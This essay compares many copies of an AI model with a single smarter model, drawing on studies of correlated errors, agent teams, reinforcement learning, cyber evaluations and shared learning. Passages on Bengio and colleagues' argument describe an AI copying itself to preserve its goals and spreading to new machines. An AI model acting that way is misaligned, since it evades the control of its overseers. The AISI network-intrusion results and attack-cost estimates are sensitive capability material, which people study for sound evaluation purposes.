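Repeated runs of one model can be almost identical. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) tested language models that voted on behalf of individual people, running each model five times per person. Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of the people, and Llama did so for 84% to 90%. For the groups that the models represented worst, five runs gave no measurable improvement over one. This is only one task, and the gains from repeated attempts on other tasks show that those leave more room for chance.

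Using different models instead of identical copies still leaves many shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also had more similar errors. If that trend has continued, today's models make fewer mistakes, but a second model catches a smaller share of them.

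Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how many independent judges such a panel is equivalent to. Nine models from seven families judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. A larger panel with the same average correlation would be equivalent to at most about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time.

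The choice of items may explain part of this. Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagree, and a model that differs from the human majority on those isn't always wrong.

On a second set of sentence pairs, the panel scored 77.7%, while its best member scored 84.2%. Weaker judges that share the same mistakes can outvote a stronger one. Copies are all equally good, so this can't happen among them, but they also have no stronger member whose answer the group could use.

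Researchers disagree about how alike models are when a question has no single right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) covers more than 70 models and reports that, on open-ended requests, each model repeats itself and different models produce strikingly similar replies. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the earlier work used replies to unrelated requests as its baseline, when replies to the same request are naturally more alike. They still found some excess similarity after correcting for this, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made the replies more varied, so an operator can get at least some variety from one set of weights.

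### Teams that divide the work

Copies are less redundant when they do different parts of a job. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on six kinds of task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tried four forms of team:

- In an independent team, the agents work alone, and a final step joins their outputs without checking them or taking a vote.
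- In a centralised team, a coordinator hands out the work and checks what comes back.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate with one another.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator and some direct contact between agents.

That made 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. Each arrangement had the same total reasoning budget, an average of 4,800 tokens per trial, so agents in a team had to share the tokens that a single agent could use alone.

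The changes in this table are relative to the single agent's score. On the finance task, for example, the score rose from 34.9% to 63.1%, a gain of 81%.

| Task | Single agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
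| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Overall, teams did 0.3% worse on average than single agents, with the finance and Minecraft tasks at the extremes. In the finance task, a single agent ran one search after another and covered little of the subject. A centralised team had different agents research the news, the company's official filings and the effects on its operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. The Minecraft task needs only a few steps, each dependent on the one before. An agent looks up a recipe, lays out the materials and crafts the object. Teams assigned separate agents to look up the recipe and to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used up their budget on messages.

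Kim and colleagues also found that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This fits most of the table, though the command-line tasks are below that threshold and gained almost nothing. The table covers only six tasks, and two of the tests used only 20 problems per combination. The task with the worst losses is above the threshold but also hard to divide, so either could explain the losses. The researchers' statistical model predicts absolute scores poorly, but it picks the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations that weren't used to fit it.

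Some of the losses come from the fixed budget. That condition is right for someone choosing between one agent and several, but an AI that spreads to new machines adds computing power with every copy. A group with spare computing power could let one member do the planning while the others sat idle, and it would lose nothing if it could recognise which tasks are best left to one member.

The finance result looks more like a counterexample to the premise. The single agent had the same total budget as the team, with more rounds of reasoning to make up for working alone, and still solved little more than half as many problems. A defender of the premise can reply that one copy could follow the same procedure, though more slowly, by playing every part in turn and saving notes for the coordinator. On that view, the improvement came from how the work was organised. The experiment doesn't settle this,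 because it didn't include a single agent working this way, and 4,800 tokens is far short of "however long it runs".

Adding agents to a team soon brings diminishing returns. When Kim and colleagues tried up to nine agents on web research, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a newer experiment with teams that build web applications, found that token use per agent was lowest at around eight agents and then rose. Token use doesn't measure speed or quality, so the larger teams may still have finished sooner or built something better.

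*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested groups of up to 30 copies of a single model. The title refers to the finding that people pulling on a rope each pull less hard as the group grows. Each copy answered a question alone, then debated by revising its answer twice after reading all the others'. The paper uses the spread of the final answers to calculate how many effectively different answers each group produced. On hard multiple-choice questions, 30 copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B produced about 1.2 effectively different answers, and they had agreed almost completely before the debate began. On maths problems with free-form answers, they agreed much less at first, but debate left about 1.8 effectively different answers, compared with about six when the copies couldn't see one another's work.

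A group that agrees on the right answer doesn't need variety, so these figures alone don't show that debate does harm. But debate added little beyond what copies gained by rereading only their own earlier answers. Those copies improved by up to 18 percentage points, and the results with debate differed from theirs by at most three points. Teams that mixed models from three companies kept more variety, while changes in how the copies communicated didn't help. Most of the models were small, and larger ones may make better use of each other's arguments.

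### Could copying alone take an AI past human ability?

These experiments involve at most a few dozen agents, but two arguments about much larger numbers reach bolder conclusions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI which learns by imitating people could still become more capable than people. Such an AI imitates nearly everybody who has ever written anything, so it has a wider range of knowledge than any one person. It can also use software tools and search through possibilities much faster than a person can.

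They also argue that millions of copies could exchange information at high speed, whereas people have to speak or write, and struggle to coordinate because each of them is different. An AI that tries to preserve a set of goals might also have a reason to copy itself, because each additional copy with those goals makes success more likely. They conclude that "self-replication alone may suffice" to take an imitation-trained AI past human capabilities.

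The claim is quite plausible if the comparison is with one person. A thousand copies of a competent programmer can do far more in a week than one programmer. But the advantage would not come from the number of copies "alone", because by this point in the argument each copy already has broader knowledge, better tools and greater speed than a person. The claim is much stronger if it means outperforming large human organisations, which also consist of many minds.

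Copies with shared goals would need to bargain much less, but they could still all believe the same falsehood. They would not automatically communicate quickly, either. Kim and colleagues note that agents currently have to put their reasoning into words for one another, which takes time and money and loses detail. Bengio and colleagues also mention that an AI might create improved variants of itself, which would no longer be replication.

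Genewein and colleagues make a similar argument with a more demanding standard. They find it hard to deny that having millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's hardware allows, would be the step to superintelligence. They define superintelligence roughly as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, while taking at most a tenth of the time.

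Much of this argument depends on speed. Thirty thousand experts working for ten years do 300,000 years of work, while a million copies at human speed would do more than three times as much in a single year. But where each result depends on the last, the copies would have time for only one year of successive steps, compared with ten for the experts, and by Amdahl's law extra copies can't shorten that part. If each copy also ran a hundred times as fast, the group would get a hundred years of successive steps and a hundred million years of work. The argument is far more convincing when the copies are both numerous and fast, so it isn't good evidence for what copying does by itself.

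The comparison also moves from average people to experts. Genewein and colleagues define human-level AI as roughly the level of a median person on most cognitive tasks, though they expect the first such systems to be superhuman at many of those tasks. A million median workers might not be able to do what thirty thousand specialists can, even with far more total hours of work.

Coordination would take up some of the surplus. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, centralised teams used almost four times as many tokens as a single agent. The number of reasoning turns grew faster than the number of agents, from about 7 for one agent to a predicted 157 for ten. That curve can't be reliably extended to a million copies, because it comes from very small teams and large organisations don't let everybody talk to everybody. Genewein and colleagues expect AI groups to need fewer layers of management than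 human ones, because an AI chief executive could more or less literally talk to every employee. Even so, if each of a million copies sent its coordinator a 100-token note, the coordinator would have 100 million tokens to read, so the group would probably still need some middle managers.

The harder problem is that the copies are so alike, and nobody yet knows how far different prompts can make up for this. Genewein and colleagues observe that specialisation in today's AI groups is often superficial, and that the gains often come from working in parallel. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompts can make the copies' answers more varied, but varied answers aren't necessarily better. A useful experiment would compare a thousand copies given different roles with a thousand copies given the same prompt, using equal computing power and problems whose answers can be reliably checked. If the first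 group solved problems that the second never did, researchers could then give one copy all the roles in turn to test whether the different prompts were enough to produce the gain without a thousand copies.

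## Quality: how to tell a smarter system from a larger number of weaker ones

When a system solves a hard problem, an observer often can't tell whether it thinks better than its predecessor or whether its owner ran more copies for longer. Speed and the number of copies can be measured in units, but as Katja Grace remarks in *Superintelligence 5*, it isn't obvious what multiplying the quality of a mind by ten would mean.

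Bostrom's analogies with other animals and with people who lack a cognitive ability suggest that a system can qualify as a quality superintelligence by doing intellectual work that people can't, even if it is no better or faster than people at the things they already do.

Some people can't recognise faces, although they see and remember other things normally. A hundred of them looking at a photograph of a neighbour would do hardly better than one. They could still identify the neighbour by measuring features such as the distance between the eyes and the length of the nose, then comparing the results with a list of measurements. But that might take an hour, which is too slow when meeting someone in person. Whether they can name the neighbour therefore depends on how much time and effort they can put in.

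### A test with a budget

This suggests a test. System A is better in quality than model B at a task, for a given budget of money and time, if, within that budget, A reliably solves the task and no number of copies of B does, however their owner organises them.

The copies of B get the same tools, hints and checkers as A. They can repeat attempts, divide the work or run longer, but their weights stay fixed. The time limit has to let each copy take as many sequential steps as A took, because otherwise A could pass just by being faster.

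A test of whether one system is smarter than many weaker ones has to limit how many attempts the weaker ones get, or no system could pass it. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that even choosing words at random would produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts.

The conclusion can depend on the budget. Suppose a new model solves a task half the time, at $20 an attempt. An older model costs $1 an attempt, and a free checker identifies any right answer. The table shows the chance of at least one success for two older models, one that succeeds once in a thousand attempts and one that succeeds once in a billion.

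| Budget | New model | Older model, one in a thousand | Older model, one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0% | 1% | under 0.001% |
| $100 | 97% | 10% | under 0.001% |
| $3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | under 0.001% |
| $3 billion | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% |

With $10, only the older models have any chance, because that doesn't cover one attempt by the new model. With $100, the new model passes the test against both. With $3,000, the one-in-a-thousand model matches the new model, whose only remaining advantage over it is a lower price. The one-in-a-billion model needs $3 billion to do the same, which is too much to spend on almost any single answer.

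The $3 billion cost may become affordable. If computing costs keep falling fourfold a year, the rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate, it would shrink to about $3 million in five years. If the older model's chance of success were one in 10³⁰, reaching $3 million would take forty years at the same rate. If its chance were exactly zero, no price would be low enough. So a claim that one model is better in quality should specify a date as well as a budget.

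A tiny chance of success is also hard to distinguish from zero by experiment. If a model fails all n attempts, its true chance of success could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence. After 256 failures, the chance could still be slightly above 1%, and at 1%, at least one of another 256 copies would very probably succeed.

Long tasks make the problem worse. If a copy gets through each step of a 32-step task 80% of the time, it completes the whole task about once in 1,260 attempts, so an evaluator who watches fifty complete attempts will probably see fifty failures. But if each copy can start where the last one stopped, the group needs an average of about 40 single-step attempts to finish. A fair test has to let the weaker copies continue from each other's progress wherever the task permits it.

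### Measured curves

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how scores rise as models use more tokens. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models solved about 8% of the tasks in a set of short hacking exercises only when they had at least ten million tokens per task. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million. A thousand copies that each stopped at 2.5 million tokens would have used 2.5 billion in total, and quite possibly none would have finished. Their failure would be weak evidence about their quality, because each copy stopped too early.

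*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and added earlier results from two cybersecurity tests. Each model attempted each task five times, with token budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual size and up to 999 chances to submit an answer. In one version, the model was told whether each submission was right. Splitting the tokens among several shorter attempts helped most on plain questions and least on tasks where the model works in a computer environment that keeps its state, such as repairing software.

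McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually pulled ahead of older ones at large token budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. AISI likewise reports that the gap widened as budgets grew. If newer models only did the same things with fewer tokens, older ones would have caught up. These results are fairly good evidence of better quality, at least up to tens of millions of tokens per attempt. They don't rule out that thousands of copies of an older model would have closed the gap, because five failures in five attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to about 45%.

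Some evidence suggests a smoother trade between computing power used in training and computing power used to run the model. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with ten times less computing power needs roughly 25 times more when it runs to perform as well. If that rate held for every task and any amount, a developer could make up for any deficit in training by spending more on running the model, and differences in quality would reduce to differences in price. But the rate is an average. Larger models gain more from each extra token on long, hard tasks, and smaller ones gain more on easy tasks, so the trade is worst on the long, hard tasks, where the test of quality matters most.

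### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The difference between a tiny chance and none is also central to a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this kind of training, a model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and the training makes the steps that led to right answers more likely and the others less likely. Models trained this way score much better on mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about whether they can solve problems they never could before or only solve more often the ones they already solved occasionally.

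Yue and colleagues compared the coverage, or pass@k, of trained models with that of their base models. The trained models had higher coverage when k, the number of attempts, was small, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. The base models also gave substantial probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote, which suggests that training had mostly selected among existing solutions.

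By the budget test, a trained model of this kind is better than one copy of the base model but no better than a few hundred. An AI that improved itself only in this way would match many copies of its earlier self while using less compute, and the premise that self-improvement raises quality would be false for it. The saved compute is still valuable, and a model that is usually right can work without the checker that many copies need.

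One objection is that a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and that base models benefit most from this when they get many attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that the training does reward correct reasoning even where pass@k doesn't rise. Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky answers by reading the solutions to some of the hardest problems. In a set of school mathematics problems, they looked at 25 that the base model had solved, but in less than 5% of its attempts, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. On harder competition problems, they found one for five out of six. These samples are small, but luck doesn't seem to explain the result. Guessing is also much less of a problem in programming, where a solution has to pass a series of tests.

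Other researchers think the training runs were too short. According to *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), training first concentrates probability on solutions that are already likely, which narrows the range of problems the model can solve. Once those solutions have stabilised, longer training can shift probability to unlikely but promising steps, and the model can solve a wider range of problems again.

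*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed reply. The paper starts from the fact that training typically makes only eight attempts per problem. If just one succeeds, the estimated chance of success is 1/8, and at that rate 256 attempts would all fail only about once in 10¹⁵ times. More training on that problem therefore can't noticeably raise its pass@256. It can only make the model repeat the solutions it already produces most often, and the model may no longer solve other problems that need a rarer approach.

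Their experiment with a seven-billion-weight mathematics model fits this account. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training problems, its score with one attempt on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its score with 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but more stopped being solvable, so the gains don't show in the overall score. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, the score with 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. That training had no right answers to reward, so it could only make the failed approaches less likely.

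Even so, "unsolvable" here means only that the model failed 256 times. A problem that the base model solves once in a thousand attempts will look unsolvable about three times out of four, and a fresh batch of 256 attempts will solve it about one time in four, even without training. Chance therefore explains some of the newly solved problems, though it is a less likely explanation for a rise in the overall score. If training raised a problem's chance of being solved from one in a thousand to one in a hundred per attempt, pass@256 would go from 23% to 92%. Yue and colleagues could say that training made a rare success common, while Chen and colleagues could call it a new ability. Which description fits depends on the number of attempts allowed, because the base model would almost certainly solve the problem at least once in 10,000 attempts.

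Researchers haven't settled whether this training gives a model new abilities. In May 2026, *AGPO* still described it as amplifying correct solutions that the base model already has. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports a formal result that the usual algorithms can't make progress if the model never produces a right answer. It argues that training mostly sharpens what a model can already do, but may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its competence. That seems reasonable for small, open models. The leading companies train much larger models for much longer, and Yue and colleagues thought that more training and more interaction with an environment might give a different result. They also found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs, does extend the range of problems the model can solve.

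### A network that the older model never broke into

In December 2026, AISI published a result that looks like a clear difference in quality. The task was to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so without human help in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429.

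AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. These conditions make the result less informative about attacks on real companies, but they matter less for comparing the models, provided that Sol had the same advantages.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, which puts its true success rate above roughly 78%. Sol's rate is harder to establish. A dozen failures, for example, would rule out only rates above about 22%. If Sol's rate were 1%, 300 copies would have a 95% chance of at least one break-in. If each attempt cost as much as Astra's median attempt, the total would be about $50,000, which many criminal groups could pay. To show that Astra is better in quality at this budget, AISI would have to run Sol hundreds of times, or find that it always gets stuck at the same point for the same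 reason.

There is some evidence of the second kind. Constantin reports that the Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, and that AISI hadn't seen this in its simulated networks before. If breaking in requires such work and Sol doesn't do it, Sol's chance of success may be close to zero. A difference in method like this is stronger evidence of that than a few failures in a row.

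On other hacking tasks, running more copies of the weaker model might make up much more of the difference. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular on real software and hardware, reports success rates on hard challenges of 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 39% for GPT-6 Astra. If Sol had a 17% chance of solving each hard challenge, three copies would slightly outdo one Astra, but if it could only ever solve the same 17% of them, a million copies would add nothing. An evaluator needs the results for each challenge to tell these cases apart. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier, so the test can't yet distinguish them there.

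### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous result of the year is harder to interpret. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community has certified it.

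The human guidance is fairly well documented. In an account quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says he chose to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting and steered Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. Claude then took over more and more of the work. The proof chains together many uses of a construction called a theta lift. For a sum of length X, Claude proposed a chain about √X long, which Alpöge expects to astonish other mathematicians. He writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) attributes the result to judicious and patient prompting of an unreleased model.

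Less is known about how much computing the project used. Alpöge's timeline covers six weeks, from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result that he built on, to 16 November, but it doesn't show how long any copy ran or how many ran at once. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge hasn't disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power he used, so the claim in its title is a guess, though a plausible one.

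The result is impressive by any version of the test when compared with what people had done. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for more than a century and a half, which adds up to far more human thought than Alpöge's six weeks. But the result came from a person working with an AI and building on earlier results, some of them also from AI. The failure of past mathematicians also doesn't prove that people would never have found a proof. Mowshowitz mentions one person, Alessandro Masullo, whose separate 940-page attempt is still far from ready.

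The result doesn't show whether a larger number of weaker AIs could have done the same. Claude may have had ideas that its predecessors would practically never have had. Alternatively, many copies may have tried many routes and used Lean to discard the failures, a strategy that is unusually effective with a perfect checker. Anthropic could help decide between these explanations by giving an older model the same hints, use of Lean and amount of computing, and seeing how far it gets. That model would have to be trained before the proof came out and cut off from the internet.

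The choice of the Riemann hypothesis removes the suspicion that AI systems try a great many problems and solve the ones that happen to suit them, which would be repeated sampling over problems instead of over attempts. A sceptic can suspect this of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI announced in October, each of which, Häggström notes, solves a well-known open problem. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, says the Riemann hypothesis is different because people had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

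### No single scale

These comparisons cover one task at a time, and some philosophers doubt that anyone can compare systems' overall intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea that minds can be ranked on a single scale from less to more intelligent. They define general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. There are countless goals and environments and no neutral way to weigh them, so equally reasonable formulas will give the same system very different intelligence scores.

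They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman and subhuman performance in unexpected patterns, sometimes within one field. So neither a silly mistake nor a brilliant result in one field shows whether a system has great general ability. On this view, we can't conclude from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis how well Claude would run a company.

AISI's results are consistent with this. Newer models did better than their predecessors on average, but worse on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

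The budget test survives the objection because it judges each task separately. An evaluator can report that a new model beats every group of copies of the old model within the budget at one task, that a group can match it at another, and that it has got worse at a third. A decline doesn't always count as a loss of quality. If a model's success rate on a task falls from 80% to 60%, two copies with a checker more than make up for it.

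The test can't establish which system is smarter overall. Bostrom notes, in a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, that bats interpret sonar better than people do. A bat is better in quality than an unaided human at that task, but few would call it the smarter animal. Calling one AI smarter than another overall requires choosing which tasks count. The choice is easy if the new system is better at nearly everything and worse at nothing important, as Bostrom's superintelligence would be. For current models, it is partly a matter of judgement.

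*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 essay, raises a related objection about self-improvement. It accuses Bostrom of shifting between different meanings of intelligence. He means the whole range of human mental abilities when he argues that a superintelligence would be good at designing AI. But his argument that its intelligence would then grow exponentially requires a single quantity that can grow, and a collection of separate skills may not provide one. A reader replied in a comment that an AI could improve several skills at once.

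The reply seems right, though the loop may need even less than that. An AI that improves its successors has to be good at AI research, but it can be weak at other things. Evaluators can test this ability directly by giving the same research problems to a new model and to as many copies of its predecessor as the same budget would buy. If the copies do as well, the developer could have got the same research by renting more computers to run the old model.

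## Copies that share what they learn

What copies learn while voting on an answer or doing a job is normally lost afterward unless something passes it on. Shared learning is any process by which what one copy learns changes what other copies can do. It is the strongest challenge to the premise that adding copies improves only what the group can do collectively, because a large group could use its experience to make every member more capable.

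*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of whether AI agents improve with experience, gives a formula that helps to sort the possibilities. An agent has weights θ and a stored state s, which is everything it keeps outside the weights, such as notes and saved procedures. Given new experience e, an update rule U produces

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

Copies that share notes change only the information they work from (s), not their weights (θ). To change their weights, they can pool records of their experience for later training, average their weight updates while they train, or train separately and merge the finished weights. To find out whether a single copy has become more able, an evaluator can then disconnect it from the others and test it alone.

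### Shared notes and skill libraries

The simplest way for copies to share what they learn is for one to write text that others read. The text may be a fact, a log of an earlier attempt, or a "skill", which is a file of instructions that an agent loads when a task needs it. *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026) proposes a shared store where a population of agents can save step-by-step records of their work and look up one another's. A page of notes is a few kilobytes, so it can reach every copy in under a second.

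Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillClaw*, tried this with eight simulated users, whose agents all ran the model Qwen3-Max. By day the agents worked on a benchmark of realistic computer tasks. At night another agent read all the sessions, grouped them by the skill used, compared successes with failures, and rewrote skills or drafted new ones. The system tested each candidate against the current version and gave it to all eight users the next morning only if it did better.

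| Kind of task | Day 1 | Day 6 | When the score rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 54.0% | 60.3% | Day 2 |
| Search and retrieval | 22.7% | 34.6% | Days 2 and 4 |
| Creative work | 11.6% | 21.8% | Day 2 |
| Safety and alignment | 24.0% | 32.0% | Day 5 |

These gains came from mundane lessons, such as the new search skill's instruction to check that an input file exists before reading it. In a smaller test with three custom requests, one round of rewriting raised the score for saving a report from 28% to 100%, because the agents had lacked details such as where to save it and in what format. The score for working out deadlines, which takes more judgement, rose only from 41% to 48%.

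Some of the gains in the table may not be real. On the nights before the second rise in search and the only rise in safety, the system added no new skill. It retested the skills it already had and got a higher score, which could be luck. The experiment also didn't include a comparison with one user's agent that learned from its own sessions for eight times as long, so we can't tell how much the sharing contributed.

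A good skill file lets a copy do things it couldn't do before, even if the other seven users leave, as long as it keeps the file. The copy's weights are unchanged, so the improvement comes from the file. The budget test for quality gives both systems the same hints, so an older copy would get the same file and have the same advantage.

How much a copy gains from notes depends on its underlying model. According to *Claude Fable 5*, a blog post about Anthropic's announcement of that model, the same memory helped Fable 5 three times as much as it helped the earlier Opus 4.8. Sharing notes also spreads mistakes, since a faulty skill can reach every copy as fast as a good one. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) points out that a shared library depends on controlling how updates spread as well as on their quality.

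### Pooled experience for later training

Copies can also send records of their work, along with any scores or corrections they received, to a developer who trains the next version of the model on this data. Every copy of that version then starts with the lessons in its weights, so it keeps them without needing a file, even when disconnected.

The records are small. A copy that writes at about the speed of human thought, 380 words a minute, produces roughly 730,000 tokens a day, or about three megabytes of text. Learning from the records takes much longer than sending them, because the developer has to select useful ones, train on them without damaging the model's other abilities, and test the result before releasing it.

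Records can also mislead. Genewein and colleagues note that watching someone else's decisions is not always enough to learn how to make them. Suppose an experienced clerk phones suppliers before approving their invoices, but the log shows only the approvals. A learner may conclude that checks are unnecessary. AI copies should have less trouble with this than people do, because an operator can store everything a copy read before it acted.

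### Averaged updates

AI copies are most like a single mind with many bodies when they share what they learn during training. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton describes thousands of identical agents that each look at a different dataset and then share what they have learned by averaging their weight changes. He argues that this is why chatbots like GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person. A learning system that depends on the quirks of its own hardware, as a brain does, can't exchange weights with another. It can only teach by having a pupil imitate its outputs, and Hinton calls education "a slow and painful process".

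His argument rests on an exact piece of arithmetic. Suppose N copies all have the weights θ, and each takes a batch of m examples. Copy i computes a gradient gᵢ, which says how the error on its examples would change if each weight changed slightly, averaged over those m examples. The copies then average their gradients:

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

Each gᵢ is a sum over m examples divided by m, so g is the sum over all N × m examples divided by N × m. A single learner with the weights θ and all N × m examples would compute the same g. If η is the step size, the copies and the single learner all move to

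θ′ = θ − ηg

Suppose a model has one weight, and one copy's data would raise it by 2 while another's would raise it by 4. Averaging the two changes raises the weight by 3, which is also how much a single learner with both sets of data would raise it.

The result is exact, apart from rounding, if the copies start from the same weights, use equal batches, and average their gradients before the training program rescales them. If the copies start from different weights, they compute their gradients at different points, and the average no longer gives that result.

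Developers already use this equivalence to train large models, by splitting each batch among many chips and combining the gradients. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) describes a case that looks much more like a population of copies. OpenAI trained one set of weights for its agent for the video game Dota 2 on play from tens of thousands of game environments running in parallel, with more than a million time steps in each batch.

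After each exchange, every copy has the new weights, so the N copies have together produced one improved model and are all running it. Even when disconnected from the others, each copy is better than any of them was before the exchange. The premise that adding copies brings only collective gains is therefore false for copies that learn this way.

A defender could reply that training, not copying, improved the model. One copy could work through all the data alone and end up just as able, only much later. That is correct, and replication and training are separate operations. But the number of copies determines how soon the better model exists, so estimating how dangerous a population will be next month requires knowing both how many copies there are and whether they can train on what they see.

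### How many copies can usefully learn at once

Learning from more data at once makes each step more accurate, but accuracy is only worth so much. A model has to take a step, see where it has landed, and compute a new direction from there. McCandlish and colleagues measured the trade-off between the number of steps S and the number of examples E that a model needs to reach a given level of performance. Their results roughly follow

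(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

where S_min is the fewest steps that would be enough with unlimited data per step, and E_min is the fewest examples that would be enough with unlimited steps. They define the critical batch size B_crit as E_min/S_min. If every step uses a batch of B examples, then E = B × S, and solving for S gives

S = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

This has the same form as Amdahl's law. S_min is the part that has to happen in sequence, and the rest shrinks as copies are added. Suppose that B_crit equals the data from 1,000 copies:

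| Copies | Steps needed, as a multiple of S_min | Examples used, as a multiple of E_min |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,001 | 1.001 |
| 100 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.001 | 1,001 |

The first thousand copies cut the number of steps about 500-fold. Going from 1,000 copies to 10,000 cuts it only about 1.8-fold more and uses 5.5 times as much data. A million copies finish only slightly sooner than 10,000. Beyond the critical batch size, the owner would do better to have the extra copies learn something else.

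B_crit depends on how much the gradients from individual examples differ. In a simplified version, McCandlish and colleagues estimate it by dividing the variance of these gradients by the squared length of the average gradient. Early in training, almost any example's gradient points in the right direction, so a small batch is enough. Later, what the model still has to learn is subtler, the gradients point in many different directions, and a larger batch helps. The useful batch size ranged from tens of thousands of examples for image recognition to millions of time steps for Dota. They acknowledge that the derivation makes several unrealistic assumptions, but it predicted the right order of magnitude on the tasks they tried.

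Research on language models supports the idea that the limit rises as training goes on. *Power Lines* (2025) cites a fit in which B_crit, measured in tokens, is 22.91 × D^0.47, where D is the number of training tokens, and reports similar scaling in its own runs. Under that fit, ten times as much training data would raise the useful batch size about threefold. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) finds that the curve relating steps to batch size changes a lot with the amount of training data but hardly at all with model size. So a model that has already learned a lot can make use of more copies than one early in training.

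### 2,500 years of learning in a day

The best-known forecast of parallel learning is in *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. He predicted that the copies of a typical large model in 2030 could together do 2,500 human-equivalent years of learning per day, and he credits the argument to Hinton. The figure assumes a million copies learning at human speed, which gives a million days of learning per day, or about 2,700 years, which he rounds down.

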